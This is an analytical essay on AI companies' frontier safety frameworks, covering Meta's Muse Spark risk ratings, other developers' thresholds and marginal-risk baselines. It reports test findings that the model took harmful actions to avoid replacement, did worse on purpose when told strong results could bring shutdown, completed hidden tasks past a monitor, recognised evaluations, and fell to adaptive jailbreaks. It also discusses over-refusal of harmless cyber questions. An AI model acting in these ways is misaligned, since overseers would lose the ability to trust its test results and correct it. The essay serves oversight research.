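Open model A is evidence that Meta's safeguards may not have prevented much harm. It was close to the best open-weight model of the time and did about as well as Muse Spark. It refused some tasks at first, but Meta got round most of these refusals by rewriting the instructions that set the model's safety policy, which anyone running the model could also do. On these tasks, Muse Spark therefore resembles the case in which a third developer has already released an unguarded model. But running a very large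 model takes more effort than opening a free assistant in WhatsApp or Instagram, so a few people who would not have set up an open-weight model might have misused an unguarded Meta AI.

### The safeguards that followed

Under the framework, Meta could release a "high" risk model only after it had put safeguards in place and confirmed through testing that they reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Its layered safeguards included training and product-level filters that made Meta AI refuse dangerous requests, and other systems that deterred people who kept trying and tracked users' behaviour over long periods. Meta withheld details of these safeguards to avoid helping people evade them.

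The framework gives an unusually concrete example of sufficient safeguards. On the BioTIER test, Meta wants a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests, and at least 40% when the requester uses typical jailbreaks. Meta AI refused 98% of the plain requests and stayed far above 40% against five standard jailbreaks. The versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that Meta examined would have had difficulty meeting these minimums.

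The jailbreak result is less impressive than it looks because Meta used fixed attacks, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting to the model's answers. In a test of forbidden requests that went beyond biology, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark was tested without Meta AI's extra filters, so the finished product may be stronger. But Meta left adaptive attacks on the chemical and biological safeguards for future work, and these attacks matter most if the threat is someone working on a weapon for months.

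Meta relied on the same safeguards when it added a mode with stronger reasoning. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that the new mode may amplify existing capabilities, but concludes that the mode brings no new kind of risk and that the existing safeguards are adequate.

### The two lower ratings

Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as "moderate or lower", a level at which its framework requires no specific safeguards before release. Meta first tests models on simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If a model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta needs no further tests. Otherwise, the model counts as "high" risk until it has taken harder tests. Muse Spark solved 79% of one set of puzzles and 86% of another. These are averages across categories, so it must have scored above 75% in at least one.

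The rating then came down after harder tests, which the security company Irregular ran independently with 20 attempts at each. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 tasks that required a single type of attack, but none of the ten that required a complete attack across several machines. It could often find a way into a network but then failed to move through it. Meta's example of a "high" result is at least one complete attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off alarms, and Muse Spark was not close to this.

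A developer that wanted a low rating could test its model badly. Meta's results include a check against this. Meta used its own software tools to run Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, and got 72.2%, slightly more than Anthropic had reported. Muse Spark did far worse with the same tools, so poor tools do not explain its low score.

The rating for loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, is harder to assess. Meta tested whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research so much that safety testing could not keep pace, and whether it could escape monitoring. The model won a medal in 15.8% of the machine-learning competitions in the test, far below the 60% that Meta treats as a warning sign. When Meta told it to complete a hidden task alongside its main one without alerting a monitor, it succeeded in 8.8% of attempts.

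These results show that the model lacked certain abilities, but its behaviour was less reassuring. In simulated office scenarios where harm was the only way to keep its goal or avoid replacement, Muse Spark took a harmful action 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The "moderate or lower" rating therefore depends heavily on the model being too weak to do serious harm, and Meta would need to revisit it as the model improved or gained new powers. Meta noted in April that Muse Spark did not yet work as an independent agent in its products. Three months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented a successor built for that kind of work.

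### A model that recognises tests

All these ratings rely on the assumption that a model behaves in tests roughly as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives reason to doubt this. Meta reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, saw more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark often labelled the scenarios "alignment tests", named organisations such as Apollo, and gave the test as its reason for behaving well.

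Meta investigated whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour by comparing responses in which the model mentioned being tested with responses in which it did not. It found a significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations. This slightly understates how common the effect was, because the 20 include some evaluations in which the model showed no awareness. The detailed comparison covers ten. None of the three affected evaluations measured dangerous capabilities, but Meta could only detect awareness that the model put into words.

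The main worry with a capability threshold is that a model might deliberately do badly and so appear safe. In the chemical and biological evaluations, Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested in at most 2.1% of responses on any one evaluation. When Meta told it that a strong performance could lead to its shutdown, its average score fell by less than four percentage points, and the drop was significant on two of six tests. Apollo found a larger effect, a 32% rate of underperformance, in tests that spelled out how the results would affect deployment.

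Deliberate underperformance would barely affect the chemical and biological rating, which was already "high". It would matter much more for cyber and loss of control, where Meta gave lower ratings because the model did poorly. Yet Meta looked for deliberate underperformance only in chemistry and biology. The cyber result probably still holds, since the model had a specific and believable weakness in moving between machines, but the loss-of-control rating is less well supported.

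### The limits of grading yourself

Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, assign the model's pre-safeguard risk level. They also decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to deploy the model. Apollo, Irregular and several biosecurity consultancies supplied tests and advice, but none of them set the ratings.

Meta also chooses the tests and the passing scores. It has no fixed set of evaluations for every model, which is reasonable in a young science but leaves room to choose convenient ones. Some of the passing scores are generous. In the hidden-task test, Meta treats monitoring as effective if the model completes both tasks undetected in fewer than 60% of attempts, so a model that did this half the time would pass.

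The timing also made outside scrutiny harder. Because Meta released the framework and the model together, nobody could hold the company to the new text while it was developing Muse Spark. The full safety report is dated 28 April, twenty days after Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, so outsiders probably could not examine all the evidence before the public started using the model.

A company that rates its own risks has an obvious motive to rate them low, so Meta's "high" rating is more believable than its two lower ones. But the "high" rating may have put little extra burden on Meta. Before the launch, Meta had tried early versions of Muse Spark on a small share of its users, and these versions already had the chemical and biological protections. By the time Meta settled on its final rating, it had much of what it needed to release a "high" risk model.

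### Would Meta have added the safeguards anyway?

Meta would probably have added most of these safeguards without a threshold. The best evidence comes from cyber, where Meta added product-level filters and monitoring even though it had rated the risk "moderate or lower". Meta's framework includes a general commitment to test whether models refuse dangerous cyber requests, but the rating itself did not require these safeguards for release. With them, the fast version of Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless cyber questions, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark without the extra protections. If Meta accepted these extra refusals where its threshold required nothing, it would probably have guarded against biological weapons without a threshold too.

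The refusal rates suggest the same thing. A company that cared only about meeting its framework could have stopped near 80% on BioTIER, but Meta reached 98%. Meta had other reasons to be careful, because a very large number of people use Meta AI through the company's apps, and a story about the assistant helping someone make a weapon would be damaging even without a framework.

Comparisons with other companies do not settle the matter. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer biological requests, and neither developer was among the twelve companies with published frameworks. But both models are also open-weight and their developers have different customers, so any of these differences could explain the gap. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks, yet their models refused much less than Meta AI did.

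The framework may have had more influence on testing and disclosure. Without it, Meta might still have trained its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but it would have had less reason to write 44 tasks about the obstacles to making weapons, or to publish results showing that its own model did well on them. Testing and disclosure cost money and invite criticism, so they are a modest form of binding, though a much weaker one than the promise to hold back a model.

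The framework could also have affected Meta's decision to keep the weights private, which The Decoder called a notable break from the company's earlier strategy. For an open release, the framework requires Meta to consider attackers who can retrain the model, and retraining can remove refusals. The safeguards that brought Muse Spark down to "moderate or lower" would therefore have counted for much less. If Meta had wanted to release the weights in April, this requirement would have been the framework's greatest constraint. But Meta may also have had commercial reasons to keep its best model private, and its published reasoning doesn't show whether those reasons or the framework drove the decision.

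Meta's later choices fit either explanation. In October, Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that anyone could download the weights of a newer model in the family. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies that model as Muse Spark 1.2. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept the more advanced Muse Wonder private. The April tests cannot show whether the open release was safe, because Meta had assumed that users would not have the weights and did not test what happens when someone retrains the model to cause harm.

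## What companies behind the frontier have promised

Most companies behind the frontier promise less than Meta does. Microsoft, xAI, Amazon, Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere have published frameworks, but three of the six set no capability threshold. The table draws on Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), xAI's current framework (2026) and, for the other four, METR's December 2025 comparison.

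| Company | Capability threshold | Promises to halt release | Promises to halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Mentioned but not published | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

In December 2025, METR found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each contained a threshold and promises of both kinds of halt. Of these six companies behind the frontier, only Microsoft had all three at the time. The difference between the two groups has since shrunk, because xAI added a promise about development in June 2026 and the leaders weakened their promises to pause.

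All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which called for risk thresholds and for halting development and deployment if risks could not be kept below them. Amazon, Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere promised less in their own frameworks.

### Microsoft's two-stage test

Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, and treats high scores as an early sign that a model might be dangerous. Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment, in which testers use fine-tuning, better prompts or extra tools to bring out its full abilities.

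Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each type of risk. In biology, a model is "high" risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education trying to make a known weapon, or to an expert trying to make a new one. Microsoft must add safeguards to a "high" or "critical" model and retest it until the rating falls to "medium" or "low". It promises to pause both development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough, and to publish each model's risk classification. It has not yet set thresholds for two of its five risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

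Microsoft says it uses the first stage because it builds many models for speed and efficiency and wants to spare the less capable ones unnecessary tests. This is sensible, but the first stage could miss a dangerous model from a company behind the frontier. Suppose the leading companies' models crossed a biological threshold a year ago and Microsoft's newest model crosses it today. The first stage might not flag this dangerous model, because it is a year behind the frontier and Microsoft does not say what score counts as a frontier capability.

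Microsoft's rule for choosing tests could make this worse. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so it has to switch to harder ones as those models improve. A model with the same abilities would then score lower than on the old tests. Microsoft could avoid the problem by setting a low passing score, or by screening directly for dangerous capabilities, which it intends to do once the tests for them are good enough.

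The screen also covers models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned, including other companies' models. Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the base model. If Microsoft does not know that figure for another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. This is more than half of what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot needed to train Kimi K2.5, so a lot of fine-tuning could escape the screen. This gap seems to matter, because Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at exploiting software flaws through later training alone.

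### Amazon's missing pause

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Thresholds for three risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses any of them without appropriate safeguards. In 2025 it tested its Nova Premier model against all three and judged it safe to release. But METR does not list Amazon among the companies that promise to halt development, so Amazon could keep training a model it had promised not to deploy.

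This gap may be small for weapons and cyberattacks, because most people who would misuse a model can't do so unless Amazon releases it or someone steals the weights. The gap is larger for automated AI research. A company would get most of the benefit, and create much of the danger, by using such a model internally, and a promise about release does little to limit internal use.

A follower also gives up much less by promising to halt only release. It loses some sales, but its researchers can keep working and catching up with the leaders. Halting development would put it further behind, perhaps permanently, so a promise to do that is the one a follower has most reason to leave out.

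### Frameworks without thresholds

NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere have not set a capability threshold, so they cannot announce that a model has crossed one. Their promises therefore fail the first condition given earlier for a binding promise.

NVIDIA sorts its models into risk categories according to their capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. It considers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. Of the six companies, only NVIDIA promises to halt development without also promising to halt release. This may make little practical difference, because a company that stops work on a model is unlikely to release it. The lack of a threshold is a bigger problem, because outsiders cannot tell when the halt should begin.

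Naver's framework covers misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, and loss of control. The company promises to hold back a model it cannot make safe enough. Of the twelve companies with frameworks, only Naver includes no measures to protect model weights. Anyone who stole the weights could use a model that Naver had decided not to release.

Cohere mostly addresses harms that already happen, including malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Its reason is that it builds models for businesses. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because a company that knows its customers can restrict what they do and cut off those who break the rules. Business tools such as an insurer's document assistant are also unlikely to be used in a biological attack.

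But the type of customer doesn't change what a model can do. As training gets cheaper, Cohere may well reach capabilities that the leading developers once treated as dangerous. If someone then stole a model, or Cohere let the public download one, its argument would fail because people other than its customers could use the model. If Cohere is right that its models will never be dangerous, adopting a threshold would require little beyond testing.

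### How xAI removed its numbers

xAI, which began calling itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, has made its framework broader but harder to check. The version that xAI (2025) dated 30 December 2025 contained two numerical limits. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

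These limits applied to a model's behavior, so xAI had to meet them even if its model was far behind the frontier. This is an advantage over a capability threshold, which requires nothing of a company until its model is strong enough. The limit on lying was weak, since a model could lie 49% of the time and still pass, but the limit on weapons was a real constraint.

xAI's current framework took effect on 30 June 2026 and contains neither number. The company will now develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". It considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, how good the safeguards are, and how large a safety margin it needs, but it publishes no figure for any of these. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers without saying what they are.

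The new version improves on the old one in some ways. It adds large-scale manipulation to the list of risks and extends the promise to development. xAI also takes cyberattacks more seriously. In December, it relied on its basic refusal policy for these because outside tests had put its models below the level of a human professional. In June, it acknowledged that leading models could already give attackers meaningful help and included filters and monitoring among its defences.

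However, xAI removed useful detail on biological weapons. The December version listed steps that Grok should not substantially help ordinary users with, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or growing it in animal cells. The June version has no such list. It applies heightened safeguards to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop or use these weapons, but a careful user with that intent would hide it.

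It is unclear whether xAI dropped the 1-in-20 limit because the limit was inconvenient. The new framework took effect eight days before the launch of Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which covers both models, suggests that Grok 4.5 might have met the limit anyway. On xAI's own sets of dangerous requests, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of the biology requests and 96.7% of the chemistry ones, while Grok 4.6 refused every request in both sets.

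Results were worse on a harder test, in which Grok 4.5 refused 83.3% of the most sensitive biology questions from users who showed no malicious intent, and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7%. xAI appears to have run this test without its production filters, so the finished products may refuse more. Whether Grok 4.5 would have met the old limit depends on how many of these questions xAI counted as restricted.

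### Is Grok 4.6 below the threshold?

xAI reported that both models were below its thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), it described the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". A month later, it wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the thresholds defined in its framework. But the published framework does not define any, so nobody outside the company can check.

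Other companies have rated models with comparable or lower test scores as high risk. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in both biology and cyber (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 with Meta's Muse Spark on a virology test (VCT) and a software vulnerability test (CyberGym).

| Model | VCT (%) | CyberGym (%) | Developer's biology rating | Developer's cyber rating |
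|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 49.7 | 43.5 | High | Moderate or lower |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4 | 79.7 | Below threshold | None given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.6 | High | High |

These scores do not show that xAI was wrong. The companies ran the tests in different ways, and Meta based its rating mainly on its harder weapons tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol might also be much better than Grok 4.6 at carrying out complete cyberattacks, which CyberGym does not measure.

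Still, xAI's evidence for its biology rating is thin. The biology and chemistry results are all benchmark scores, and the card describes no trial in which people used Grok to plan or carry out a task, although xAI's framework mentions such studies as an option. xAI argues that the scores indicate limited help for an "already-trained actor", but many frameworks are mainly concerned with people who have little training. By the cautious standard that Anthropic and Meta used, xAI has not published enough to rule out a dangerous capability in Grok 4.6.

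The rating matters less because xAI also has safeguards for models below the threshold. It trains Grok to refuse requests for help with weapons and reports that few jailbreaks succeed. On some products, which the card does not identify, it adds filters for biological and chemical weapons.

xAI's Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or ambiguous hacking requests in HackerBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7%. xAI wrote the test, and its rivals may choose to answer more of the ambiguous requests because cybersecurity defenders make them too. But the result is some evidence that a company can have fairly strict safeguards even if its framework is vague.

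xAI's comparisons with its rivals also need care. In July, its CyberGym chart put Grok 4.5 at 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0%, because Opus had refused every task. In August, xAI replaced the zero with the score Anthropic had measured without safeguards, 78.1%. The July chart made Grok look far more capable than a leading model when the two were nearly level.

### Promises and release dates

xAI's record also shows how a company can publish a framework on time without accepting much of a constraint. Its first draft met the Seoul deadline of early 2025, but xAI (2025) said it would apply only to models "not currently in development". The company expected to publish an updated version within three months. The full framework from xAI (2025) is dated six months after the draft.

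| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February 2025 | xAI dates its draft framework |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI dates its full framework |
| 30 June 2026 | The version without numerical limits takes effect |
| 8 July 2026 | xAI launches Grok 4.5 |
| 14 July 2026 | xAI dates the Grok 4.5 model card |
| 12 August 2026 | xAI launches Grok 4.6 and dates its model card |

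Grok 4 came out while the update was overdue. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. It is unclear whether the release broke the draft framework, because xAI may already have been developing Grok 4 in February. If so, the draft did not apply to xAI's most capable model, and the delay left that model without a framework at launch.

xAI has since become faster at publishing test results. The card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the model's launch. The card for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August, the same day as the launch according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). xAI corrected some of the Grok 4.6 results five days later, including those for HackerBench. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI now promises a detailed card for every frontier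 model. New disclosure laws may explain part of this improvement.

xAI's disclosures therefore improved while its framework became vaguer. Outsiders can now see many of Grok's scores soon after a launch, but they cannot see which score would have stopped the launch. The same problem affects the company's claims about newer models. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported that Grok 4.7 had set records for blocking harmful requests in September. One of the two records was on HackerBench, the company's own test.

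In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for its overall safety record and moved it from fourth place to seventh.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the research group SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of the twelve frameworks. It scores each company on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weights the results. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes and checks the decisions.

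Anthropic, a leader, scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. This is consistent with followers promising less, but even Anthropic's score is low, so followers could not reach a high standard by copying the best single framework. Followers also don't trail on every criterion. Only four of the twelve companies scored anything for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75%, while G42, Microsoft and Cohere each got 25% for mentioning a similar role.

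Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because they test mainly for familiar dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audits, and most had only early research plans for preventing a loss of control.

Many companies also say that they "may" take an important step, such as pausing, which lets them avoid it without breaking a promise. For example, xAI's current framework says that the company "may" shut a system down if running it would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk.

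The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and it recommends that companies publish a list of changes with the reasons for them. Microsoft's 2026 framework includes such a list. xAI's June 2026 framework, published after the study, doesn't explain why xAI removed the numerical limits.

These scores measure how complete a company's written promises are, not how dangerous its models are or whether it keeps its word. Cohere could deserve its 8% and still pose less risk than Anthropic if Cohere's models are much weaker. Companies also got credit for including a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could raise its score by adding promises it never has to act on. The scores are much more useful for finding what is missing from a framework than for predicting what a company will do when a safeguard delays a launch.

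### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, one of the Seoul signatories without a framework, came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all got failing grades. Mistral has set no public threshold, so no specific test result would oblige it to delay a model.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They agreed to create safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work. These practices are useful whether or not a company is at the frontier. But the signatories did not set capability thresholds or promise to halt a model that crossed one, so these are not if-then commitments.

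The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In 2025 they proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risks. They tested a range of leading models and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. Chinese companies could copy the framework, but it does not commit any of them to follow it.

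None of the five best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models was among METR's twelve companies in December 2025. Zhipu and MiniMax had signed the Seoul commitments, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. Several of the five are closer to the frontier than Cohere or Naver, which do have frameworks, so whether a company has a framework is a poor guide to how capable its models are.

A company's promises are an imperfect guide to its behavior. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks even though no published threshold required it to. But without a published threshold, nobody could judge whether two weeks was enough.

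## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The claim that a follower's safeguards prevent nothing is a claim about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds over a stated baseline. If *R* is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, then:

marginal risk = *R*(baseline plus the new model) − *R*(baseline)

Anyone who says that a follower adds no risk because equally capable models already exist is including those models in the baseline. If the baseline excludes them, the same follower may add a great deal of risk. The choice of baseline does not affect total risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe from all sources together.

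Companies rely on marginal risk partly because total risk is hard to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that catastrophes are rare and leave little data. Testers can still compare what people achieve with and without a model, even if nobody knows the overall chance of an attack.

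*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk to assess dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than dangers it creates. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The 2.53× uplift that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 is a relative figure, so we cannot calculate from it how many more attacks to expect.

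### Four baselines

Developers compare their models with a world without general-purpose AI, the models of a fixed year, their own previous model, or rivals' current models. To see how much the choice of baseline matters, suppose a follower's new model without safeguards would give a determined novice a 6% chance of making a biological weapon, and a rival's model without safeguards already gives the same chance. The numbers in the table are invented.

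| Baseline | Novice's chance at the baseline | Novice's chance with the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general-purpose AI | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| Models of 2023 | 1.5% | 6% | 4.5 points |
| The developer's last model | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Rivals' current models | 6% | 6% | 0 points |

Suppose the company's framework requires safeguards when a model adds at least three points over the baseline. The company would need safeguards if the baseline were 2023 or no AI at all, but not if it were the company's previous model or its rivals' models.

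A follower that measures marginal risk against a world without general-purpose AI gets the same answer however many rivals are ahead of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate this baseline. The researchers take an attack scenario and use historical rates, past incidents and expert advice to estimate each quantity in it as if language models did not exist. They then estimate how much risk the models add. Estimating the baseline will probably get harder as AI spreads into search engines and laboratory software, because a control group without AI will resemble real attackers less and less.

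A baseline set at a fixed year, such as 2023, also holds conditions unrelated to AI at that year's level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that threats change for reasons other than AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for example, a developer using a 2023 baseline would wrongly attribute part of the change in risk to AI. The Forum, an industry body, also warns that developers may be unable to keep to a fixed standard if competitors use weaker safeguards. In June 2025 Anthropic was using a 2023 baseline to judge a model's risk before safeguards.

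A developer's own last model is a good baseline for spotting sudden jumps, but the developer can stay under almost any limit by spreading the increase over more releases. In the example, going from 1% to 6% would break the three-point limit if it happened in one release, but not if it were split into two releases that each added 2.5 points. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection to marginal risk in general.

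Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, use "post-AI" for a baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed companies' frameworks and found that companies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. For example, the weapons threshold in Amazon's first framework concerned help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues note that the existing tools might include other models. If they include a rival's chatbot, a follower's model that only matches it provides no additional help by this measure.

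### Risk creep

When companies measure only the risk they add to the current situation, the result can be what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Each new model raises the risk by too little to cross any company's threshold, then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The LessWrong post gives a simple example in which ten companies each add one percentage point in a month, so the total rises by ten points. This can happen without any company breaking its own rule, and no company is responsible for tracking the total.

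The choice of baseline matters a good deal for followers. A leader that moves the frontier will show some marginal risk under any of the four baselines, but a follower that uses its rivals' models as the baseline may show none for years, even as total risk rises, because similar models are always released before its own.

European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard gets stricter as trains get safer. If an AI company instead compares its model with the least guarded rival, its standard gets looser whenever someone releases a less guarded model. Williams and colleagues observe that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

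*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using all available models as the baseline for a similar reason. Models without adequate safeguards are already widespread, so almost any new model would pass. The paper instead recommends comparing a model with standard tools such as internet searches.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) still listed this as unsolved. Developers had no shared baseline and no agreed way to measure risk that would both allow comparison between companies and detect a gradual rise across the industry.

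### How Meta changed its baseline

Meta's two frameworks show that a few words can matter a lot. Meta published the first in February 2025, when it released its models with open weights and expected to continue doing so (Meta, 2025). It published the second in April 2026, with Muse Spark.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic outcomes covered | Those nobody can bring about with existing tools and resources | Those nobody can bring about with existing tools and resources but without general-purpose AI |
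| "High" risk | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario | Deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| "Critical" risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Developing the model could substantially contribute to one, or deploying it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Response to "high" risk | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
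| Response to "critical" risk | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable |

Under Meta's 2025 definition, a model uniquely enabled a threat scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A follower's model could almost never meet this test. A leader's model would also fail it once a rival had caught up, because if either model were unavailable, the scenario would still occur with the other. Two equally dangerous models would therefore both be classed as less than critical.

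The "high" level did not require uniqueness, but a developer behind the frontier could have avoided it too. Meta described uplift studies as comparing people using the model with a control group using textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If those models were as good as Meta's, the study would find no uplift. The outcome might also fall outside the framework, because a rival's model would now be among the existing tools that could cause it. The Frontier Model Forum read Meta's wording this way in June 2025.

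The April 2026 version of Meta's framework removes most of these exceptions. Meta now asks whether a model is "a material factor" in an outcome, and its baseline is a world without general-purpose AI. The cyber scenarios changed similarly. In 2025 Meta compared the cost of an AI-driven attack with black-market prices for services, and in 2026 it compares that cost with what attackers could do without frontier AI.

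Muse Spark illustrates the difference, because one open-weight model did about as well on Meta's weapons tasks. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark gave little uplift over what was already available and rated it "moderate", which allowed release. Under the 2026 wording, Meta rated it "high" and had to show that its safeguards worked.

Meta might not have made that argument, and it would probably have added safeguards anyway. Meta's wider test means that more of a follower's models will reach the upper levels, but Meta also softened the consequences when it made that change. It used to have to stop development of a model rated "critical" if it could not mitigate the risk, and now it may continue if it judges the risk acceptable.

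Parts of the old baseline remain. One of the two routes to a "critical" rating still includes the phrase "uniquely enable", although Meta has dropped the sentence about "this particular model" and now says only that the model must be "an essential controlling factor". Meta's definition of an uplift study also still gives the control group access to existing AI models. That choice of control group could greatly affect a future rating. In Anthropic's weapon-planning trial, for example, Claude Opus 4's uplift would have fallen from about 2.5× to 1.5× if the control group had used Claude Sonnet 4 and done as well as the participants who did.

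Meta's list of key changes includes the new threshold wording but not the new baseline for outcomes. The baseline may matter more than the wording for a company behind the frontier.

### Five equal models

The sceptic's argument is strongest when attackers can move freely between models. Suppose five developers have equally capable models. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.2% a year if all five models are guarded and 2% if at least one is not, because attackers switch to an unguarded one.

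| Situation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| All five models guarded | 0.2% |
| One unguarded, four guarded | 2% |
| All five unguarded | 2% |

The first developer to drop its safeguards adds 1.8 points to the risk. After that, each of the other four can truthfully say that dropping its own would add nothing. If all four then drop theirs, no developer can reduce the risk by restoring its safeguards alone, though the five together could reduce it by 1.8 points.

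Each developer's marginal risk is correct, but the five figures add up to zero, while the developers' joint effect is 1.8 points. Using rivals as the baseline correctly measures what a company can achieve alone, but it doesn't measure what the group can achieve.

Expectations can produce the same result before anyone has released an unguarded model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers whether a company should count the models it expects competitors to release in its baseline. If companies did this, each might act recklessly partly because it expected the others to, and their expectations would become self-fulfilling.

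Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. None of the five companies protects the worker. Each can say that its own failure made no difference, because the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. They set aside the usual "but-for" test, under which a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct, because applying it would leave nobody responsible for the death.

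The comparison works best when several models contribute to the same harm, as when someone uses more than one to make sexual images of a person without consent. It works less well if an attacker uses only one of the five models, since the other four developers contributed nothing to the attack. That model's developer could still argue that any of the others would have served just as well. The asbestos reasoning gives a court some grounds for rejecting that defence, but Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis. They add that a company that weakened its safeguards would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable.

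### When attackers do not switch

In practice, attackers will not move freely between models. For misuse, Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold for a company to match a rival's weaker safeguards without raising total risk, assuming the models are equally capable.

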